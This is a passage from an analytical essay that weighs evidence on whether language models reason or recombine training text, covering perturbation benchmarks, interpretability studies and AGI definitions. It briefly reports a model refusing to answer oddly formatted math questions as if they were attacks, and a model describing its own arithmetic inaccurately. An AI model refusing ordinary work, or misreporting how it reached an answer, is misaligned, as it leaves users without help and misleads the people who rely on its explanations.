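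The paper supports both readings. It says that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but it doesn't say how sensitive, so a supporter can respond to any pass by asking for a harder test. It also says that accurate translation by a system trained on each language separately, without translated pairs, would seem to contradict its conclusion. But it then adds that accurate translation may not require understanding, so the conclusion could survive even that result. Only the prediction about the sum was precise enough to be clearly refuted.

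### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Success at two-digit addition is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a model might have seen all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore tested models on two-digit addition in other number bases. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second column stands for nine. To add 27 and 35, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is nine plus three, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 63. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned the procedure should do about as well as in base 10, while a model that has memorised sums will tend to give the base-10 answer, 62.

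A model could also fail because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked separately which number comes after a given one. These are the percentages for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, reasoning step by step on the additions:

| Base | Next-number check | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
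| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

Anthropic's Claude of the time scored 98.7% in base 10 and 0.9% in base 9, about what recall alone would produce. (It also failed more than half of the next-number checks in base 9, so it may not have understood the task.) GPT-4 did far too badly in base 9 for a system that reliably applies a general procedure, but far too well for one that only looks up sums. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, which are rarely used, so familiarity mattered. But recall alone probably doesn't explain why it got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

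The last column seems to me the most informative. Sixteen worked sums can't contain the answers to a thousand others, so they must have led GPT-4 to use a procedure it had mostly learned already but didn't apply by default. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap and point out that the benefit of extra examples was levelling off. They conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

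Addition was one of 11 tasks, and GPT-4 lost accuracy on the others too. It predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when told that list numbering starts at 1 instead of 0. It placed objects on a map correctly 98% of the time with the usual compass, and 9% of the time with the compass turned by 180 degrees. People would also slow down and make mistakes on these tasks. Wu and colleagues expect that people would answer correctly if they had enough time, but didn't test any. They also concede that the altered task may simply be harder, since base-9 sums, for example, have slightly more digits on average.

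Small models still showed the pattern two years later. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning from premises that contradict known facts. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of a model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models tended to give the real-world fact when the premise called for a different answer.

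### Changing the numbers in a word problem

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from Apple. The team took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in the blanks to make 50 variants of each question, which need the same steps as the original, and tested 25 models.

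The models did worse on the variants, and their scores fell further when the numbers changed than when only the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the distribution of scores on the variants, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The team also tested adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The team concluded that the models were matching patterns and could not do "genuine logical reasoning".

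Later work has considerably weakened both parts of this result. A model that is right 80% of the time will score anywhere from about 72% to 88% on a set of 100 questions, depending on which questions it gets, so a drop of three or four points on the variants could easily be luck. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others, and only 8 showed a significant drop. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to match them, and this accounted for half of the remaining drops. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop under any of the four alternative prompts that Długosz and colleagues tried.

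A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and a test with 100 original questions would miss many small drops. The fact that 21 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants is some evidence for Mirzadeh and colleagues, but it is weaker than the count suggests because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easy, every model would look worse on the variants.

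A more basic problem with the irrelevant clauses is that many may have been relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test on GPT-4o and two Claude models. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style, and the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and kept only 117 of 945. In one rejected clause, officials later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, and a solver who ignores that when adding up the points has arguably made a mistake. On the clauses GPT-5.5 kept, accuracy fell by between zero and two percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. A second, less strict AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses, with the same outcome.

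With 117 questions, this rerun could miss a real drop of three or four points, but not a drop of thirty. The filter may also have favoured clauses that are easy to ignore. Still, GPT-4o was tested in both studies, so its recovery can't be due to better models. The essay's concession that the 2024 paper was right about the models of its day therefore seems too generous, at least for GPT-4o and the added clauses.

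Newer models mostly stay accurate when problems are altered. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, at increasing strength, and only the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when distracting material was added. Results on competition problems are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, in 13 ways. Closed models generally kept most of their accuracy, but two open-weight models lost 53% and 47% of theirs on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, lost 52%, which the paper attributes to the model treating strangely formatted text as an attack and refusing to answer.

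All the models handled substitutions of meaning fairly well, but the open models failed when the text itself was distorted or encoded visually, in some cases scoring zero. A model that only matched familiar wording should have trouble with both kinds of change. A simpler explanation is that these models read text in tokens of several letters, and scrambling the letters produces tokens they have rarely seen, so they have trouble reading the question rather than solving it.

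### Likely and unlikely answers

Another way to look for signs of recombination is to keep the task fixed and vary how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding is mechanical, so accuracy shouldn't depend on how probable the hidden sentence is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones.

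This is good evidence that training a model to predict text affects its later output. The model seems to use both the letters it is given and how common each possible sentence is, and to favor the more common sentence when it can't reliably work out the letters. People do much the same when they read a smudged note. The model still got 13% of the unlikely sentences exactly right, which guessing can't explain, so the result isn't evidence that it only recombines text it has seen.

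The team repeated the test in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Accuracy was much higher, but it still ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely, and o1 wrote more reasoning for the unlikely ones. The biggest gains were on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Reasoning training therefore weakened the effect but did not remove it. A 2026 agent can avoid the effect by writing a short program that shifts the letters, since the program gives the same result however unlikely the sentence is, though the bias may well remain in the underlying network.

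### Longer puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), another Apple team with several of the same members, varied difficulty instead. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

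On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain puzzle length both failed completely. As puzzles approached that length, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Many readers took these findings as proof that the models weren't really reasoning.

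*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written with Claude and partly as a joke, made two objections that people took seriously. First, the models could write about 64,000 tokens, and listing the 32,767 moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes several times that. Second, the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat and some combinations may not be left together, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

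The objection about the river puzzle is correct. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) tested only solvable versions and found that models could solve puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The output limit explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. A list of 1,023 moves takes perhaps 10,000 tokens, which is well within the limit, yet the models were already failing at around that length. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the Hanoi task into stages, and models still had trouble at about 8 disks. Lawsen showed that models could write a program that solves 15 disks, but this is a poor reply to the parrot critique in particular, because the program appears in many textbooks.

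What the collapse says about reasoning is another matter. Suppose a system follows the right procedure and slips on one move in a thousand. It will finish 8 disks without a mistake 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. On a graph of accuracy against disks, that looks like a sudden collapse, though the system is doing the same thing throughout. The procedure in the prompt wouldn't help such a system either, since it already had the procedure. (The shrinking amount of reasoning does need some other explanation.)

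If slips are the cause, catching them should remove the collapse. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. For each move, they used fresh calls to a small model, showed it only the current position and the rule to follow, and took a vote among several answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Because people had supplied the rule and broken up the task, the result doesn't show whether models can find a method for themselves. It does show that the collapse came from how the earlier tests ran the models, not from a limit on how long a procedure a language model can carry out.

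### Problems nobody had solved

The weakness of all these tests is that the researchers knew the answers, so someone can always suspect that the training data contained something similar. Testing a model on an open problem removes most of that suspicion. It also fits the sceptics' own standard, because Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal.

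The clearest case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. No existing text contained the refutation. Most of what theorists had written about the hypothesis assumed it was true, so a system that repeats what its training text makes likely would have said it was true. The right answer was improbable in the sense used in the cipher experiments. Computers checked the proofs, so readers don't have to judge them by whether they sound right. Anthropic's paper reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI published its own.

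OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations is a more disputed case. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours to show that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

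Unpublished mathematics may have reached the model as training data, and no search of the public web could find this contamination. It may also have reached the people running the model, who then pointed the agents at a promising method. In that case the agents still had to carry the method through without a complete proof to copy, but people would have made the hardest choice. A proof checker can't rule out either possibility, because it only checks whether each step follows. To settle such a dispute, a laboratory would have to show when the model's training ended and what people told the agents, and provide dated logs of the work. Anyone who wants to use a proof as evidence of originality should ask for these records, and laboratories should ideally arrange to keep them before the work starts.

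Some sceptics say that even an original proof only combines known techniques, but this is also true of most human proofs. If "recombining" includes choosing a few ideas from a whole literature, adapting them and fitting them into an argument nobody had thought of, the word no longer describes a limitation. The claim worth testing is that a model can do little more than rearrange stored passages or follow familiar solutions with new details. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is very hard to reconcile with that claim, though it doesn't show that models are often original, or that they can be original in fields where a machine can't check the result.

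### Performance without meaning

A defender of the critique can accept all of this and still hold its conceptual claim. By Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, a system could prove every theorem in mathematics without connecting words to the world or intending to communicate anything. Formal proofs are a convenient example for them, because a proof consists of symbols arranged according to rules, and the program that checks it understands nothing. Bender has continued to argue from the distinction between form and meaning in lectures since ChatGPT made the argument famous.

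The defence is consistent, but it gives up Bender and Koller's original claim that a lack of meaning would show in a model's performance, such as in a failed test or an unhelpful answer about a bear. They also counted arithmetic as an external world that a system has to connect its words to, which is why GPT-2's trouble with three plus five was supposed to matter. If failure at sums was evidence that a model lacked meaning, success at much harder mathematics should count as some evidence against that. If no performance could count, the critique doesn't predict any failure, and people would have to test a model on a given job before arguing that it will be unreliable there.

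The thesis that form alone can't teach meaning covers only systems that learn just by predicting strings. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn something of what programs mean from unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give, and that it might learn more from text combined with other data about the world. The models of 2026 train on problems where a program checks their answers, they run code and receive the output, and many learn from pictures with captions. The thesis may be right, but it no longer applies to these models.

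Bender and Koller could fairly answer that running code connects words to the behaviour of programs, but not to coconuts or to what a frightened person on an island wants. Whether training on pictures and conversations connects words to such things well enough depends partly on the network's internal representations, which could differ between two models that give the same answers.

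## Examining a model's internal workings

Two programs can give the same answers in different ways. One program for adding two-digit numbers might look up each answer in a table of all 8,100 sums, while another adds the digits and carries. Comparing their answers wouldn't tell them apart, but changing a step inside the program might. The table program has no carry to change, but if someone changes the other program's carry from 1 to 0 while it adds 27 and 35, it answers 52 instead of 62.

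Researchers can read and alter every number in a neural network. As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token position. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. A circuit trace follows the chain of causes from the input to the output.

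### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games suit this work because everyone agrees what a correct model of the situation would be. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as C5 or F4. The training data didn't include the board, the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that C5 is next to D5.

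After training, the network's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93%. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Researchers trained probes to tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The best probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. Even a random network passes along some information about the moves, so the important comparison is between 26% and 1.7%.

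Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a more complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that a linear form does exist, with squares represented as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. Whether a disc is black is an exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't compute that function, and a linear probe has the same limitation. So a failed probe may only mean that the researchers described the property differently from the way the network stores it.

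### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, then ran the rest of the network and checked which moves it predicted.

In Othello's starting position, white has discs on D5 and E4, black has discs on D4 and E5, and black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. If the disc on D5 were black, C5 and D6 would no longer trap anything, but F3 would trap E4 along the diagonal. If a network works out moves from its internal board, changing D5 to black on that board should make it drop C5 and D6 and add F3, although no game in the training data opens with F3.

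In 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in legal play, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 edits, which produced positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The unreachable positions are the better test because no training game could contain a continuation for the model to copy.

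The Othello-GPT result is strong evidence against the idea that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. The network was never given a board, but it formed an internal representation of one and used it to predict moves. The result is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because a list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while a text about coconuts leaves out most of what there is to know about them. Experiments with a board game can't show how much of the world ordinary text determines.

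### Tracing steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nobody has a list of the right properties to probe for in an LLM, and single neurons are little help because most respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a stand-in for much of the network, built from 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next token, and drew the result as a graph. Since the graph describes the stand-in, they tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

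When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain. The graph also contained such a link, so Claude was using both a shortcut and a two-step inference.

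Another prompt was the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Claude's second line ended in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the stand-in may have lacked the right features.

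The trace of 36 + 59 shows that looking up an answer and working it out can be hard to separate. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another looked up the fact that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produced 95. So Claude uses a lookup table for pairs of digits, and it reuses the table in places that don't look like arithmetic. For example, the 6-and-9 feature was active where a citation gave volume 36 of a journal that counts its volumes from 1959, and the next token was the year, 1995. When the team substituted the feature for two 9s, the prediction became 1998.

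When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but the trace showed something different. A model's description of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why one position gathers information from another. On the remaining prompts, the model may have used similar mechanisms, or it may have relied on many memorised associations, which would be much harder to show in a clear graph. The examples are good evidence that Claude sometimes infers and plans, but they don't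 show how often. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the rhyming result on more than ten models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. The probes did well in the largest model of each family. On ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the result was specific to rhyming.

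Ma and Rui then ran each model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the activations at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other line's rhyme up to 63% of the time, with a margin of error of 15 points because they used only five pairs of lines. The effect was close to zero in every other model, even Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line while writing the second, and hardly used the information that a probe could find at the line break.

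In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test, in which a planned word must also influence the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Of the Qwen-3 models they traced, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When they edited the larger models' rhyme features in couplets, the models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

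*What's the plan?* (2026) used looser measures, such as how early in the line the coming rhyme starts to affect the model's choices, and found weak signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested. The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. On the strict definition, some models seem to plan whole lines some of the time, so the claim needs to be tested separately for each model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may push models towards planning, because a model that trains on its own output has to continue from any bad opening it writes.

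### What a successful probe leaves open

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Meta's Llama-2. People widely shared the result as evidence that LLMs contain maps of the world and are more than stochastic parrots. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out to show how easily such maps appear. They took places from the same dataset, blurred their coordinates, added many columns of random numbers and fed everything into a small, untrained network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's activations still placed new locations roughly where they belong on a world map.

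Altmeyer and colleagues found similar structure with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that finds the combinations of variables that vary most. Applied to the interest rates on US government bonds, it produced one combination that tracked the average rate and another that tracked the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists use that gap to predict recessions, but nobody thinks the technique understands the economy. The researchers conclude that meaningful patterns inside a model can't count as evidence of AGI.

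Altmeyer and colleagues are right that probes find correlations, and that a large network contains so many numbers that some will correlate with almost anything related to its input. But their map is less of a problem for Gurnee and Tegmark than it looks, because their network was given the coordinates and the probe only had to recover them, whereas Llama-2 was given names. Altmeyer and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that Llama-2's training text surely contained coordinates. That is very likely true, but the model still had to learn which coordinates go with which name. A fairer control would probe an untrained copy of Llama-2 given the same names, much as Li and colleagues did for Othello. The argument about correlations also doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers edited a model's internal representations to change an Othello board or replace Texas with California.

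### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A different problem, raised by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, is that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the principle behind its data. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this should need only a few examples to predict forces.

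Given the true forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software found Newton's law.

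Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello moves. They gave arbitrary labels to boards, trained the networks on a few examples and checked whether different move lists leading to the same board got the same label. The transformer scored 0.703 out of 1, and a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708. When they trained networks to write out the board, the boards produced often had discs of the wrong colour but the right set of legal moves.

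This is compatible with the editing experiment, which only checked legal moves. The networks seem to keep as much of the board as they need to predict moves, in a form that doesn't transfer well to other tasks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes an ideal world model as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the structure of what it represents, and the networks' internal boards preserve only part of that structure.

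The orbit result depended heavily on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had recovered the order of the bins only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. They gave their own networks plain numbers instead, and added some noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

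These networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use 100, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probes could read the force with an R² of 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. The first network thus resembled Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second resembled Newton, who explained them by forces. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour it.

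Transformers can therefore represent the forces, and the failure that Vafa and colleagues found isn't a general limit. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more, and a network exploring unknown physics wouldn't have that help. Their evidence also comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the forces to predict orbits. Even a fitted ellipse is a compact model rather than a table of stored answers, though it works only for predicting orbits and fails for other questions. The claim that a system "has a world model" therefore means little unless it specifies what the system models and which tasks the model supports.

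### Controls for a convincing study

A probing study should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network with the same inputs, and on material where the property ought to be absent. The probe should be simple, because a flexible one can memorise the labels or compute the property itself. These checks don't show that the network uses what the probe finds, so the study also needs an intervention.

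Researchers should state in advance what output they expect an intervention to produce, because damaging a network nearly always changes its output but rarely turns "Austin" into "Sacramento". They should also make equally strong changes to randomly chosen features. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off random features, performance sometimes fell, as it did when they switched off the planning features. Boosting was more informative, because it helped models choose "an" when applied to the planning features but not when applied to random ones. Testing situations that the training data can't contain, like the unreachable Othello boards, helps to rule out memorised responses. To support a claim about how a model usually works, researchers also need to choose the prompts in advance and report every failure.

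Claims that a model lacks certain knowledge need controls too. Researchers should show that their test can detect the knowledge in a system known to have it, as Vafa and colleagues did with the system that received the true masses and positions. They should also try more than one way of describing the property and presenting the data. Linear probes failed to detect the Othello board until researchers looked for "mine" and "yours", and presenting data as 7,000 unordered bins hid the distances a network would need to find the law of gravity.

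## Measuring general intelligence

Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so researchers have to choose tasks that stand in for it and decide how well a system must do on them. Most people in the debate use one of four definitions, which lead to different conclusions about the same systems.

### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's closest measurement is GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in which professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, but most jobs also involve finding out what needs to be done. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model is "highly autonomous".

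When OpenAI launched Astra, its *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a different result, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. As EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, and a score on games does not establish whether the model meets the company's own definition.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used the cruder test of whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions too.

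### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by finding which human test scores correlate. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
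|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points are divided among narrower skills. For example, one of the ten points for reasoning is for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt, and GPT-5 didn't earn that point. Its scores date from October 2025, several generations of models ago, and a 2026 model would probably do better on at least that item.

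GPT-5's total depends far more on the rule for combining the ten scores than on their weights. Counting memory storage double would lower the total only from 57% to 52%. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, a reasonable choice if an agent needs all ten abilities, would lower it to zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system at 90% with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

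"A Definition of AGI" warns about "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of its earlier work, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to weeks of experience. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 scores is also mainly about whether such a record should count as memory.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with fixing its list in advance, so that developers can't pass by picking the items their systems do best on. It also faults the definition for not specifying whether a system may wait for a prompt before each task, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether the system could work alone.

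### Learning unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A chess program is highly skilled but can't use that skill to learn anything else. Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

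The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The test consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players are not told the rules or the goal, so they must play to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

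Efficiency here is measured by the number of actions. If people need h actions for a level and the system takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. If a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼)/15, or about 47%.

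### A forecasting question

Forecasting sites need rules that let a referee decide the outcome. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The same system must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each.

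Rules like these are hard to reinterpret later, but they become outdated. MMLU was difficult for every model when it came out in 2020, and the best models passed 90% in 2024. The model car task also requires robotics, which the psychometric definition deliberately leaves out, so the question's resolution date may depend more on progress in robotic manipulation than on progress in reasoning.

| Definition | Standard for AGI | Evidence on recent systems |
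|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI) | Outperform people at most paid work | No GDPval result reported for Astra |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% across ten abilities | GPT-5: 57% |
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Learn any skill as efficiently as people | GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3: 70.3% or 100%, depending on setup |
| Forecasting question (Metaculus) | Four fixed tests, one with a robot | Exam threshold passed in 2024; model car depends on robotics |

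### From a score to an ability

*AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs. A construct is a property that researchers can't see and have to infer, and the term "construct validity" comes from it.

The validity of a general intelligence test depends partly on whether its items sample the whole ability. A driving test in an empty car park measures some driving skills but omits traffic. ARC-AGI-3 covers exploration and planning in games with fixed rules and definite endings, and it deliberately leaves out language.

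Another part of validating a test is checking whether its scores predict performance elsewhere. Psychologists have a century of such evidence about people, but it doesn't necessarily apply to machines. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits usually has a good working memory, while a model may repeat the list perfectly and still lose track of a film's plot. In one case, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor guide to whether a model could handle new problems in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup in July 2026, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem.

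Training a model on a test can raise its score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure, much as memorising an eye chart lets someone pass an eye test without seeing better. A developer can do this without leaked answers by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking its solutions with a program and training on the ones that work. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's code numbers for colours in its reasoning (3 for green and 6 for magenta) though the prompt didn't mention ARC or the code.

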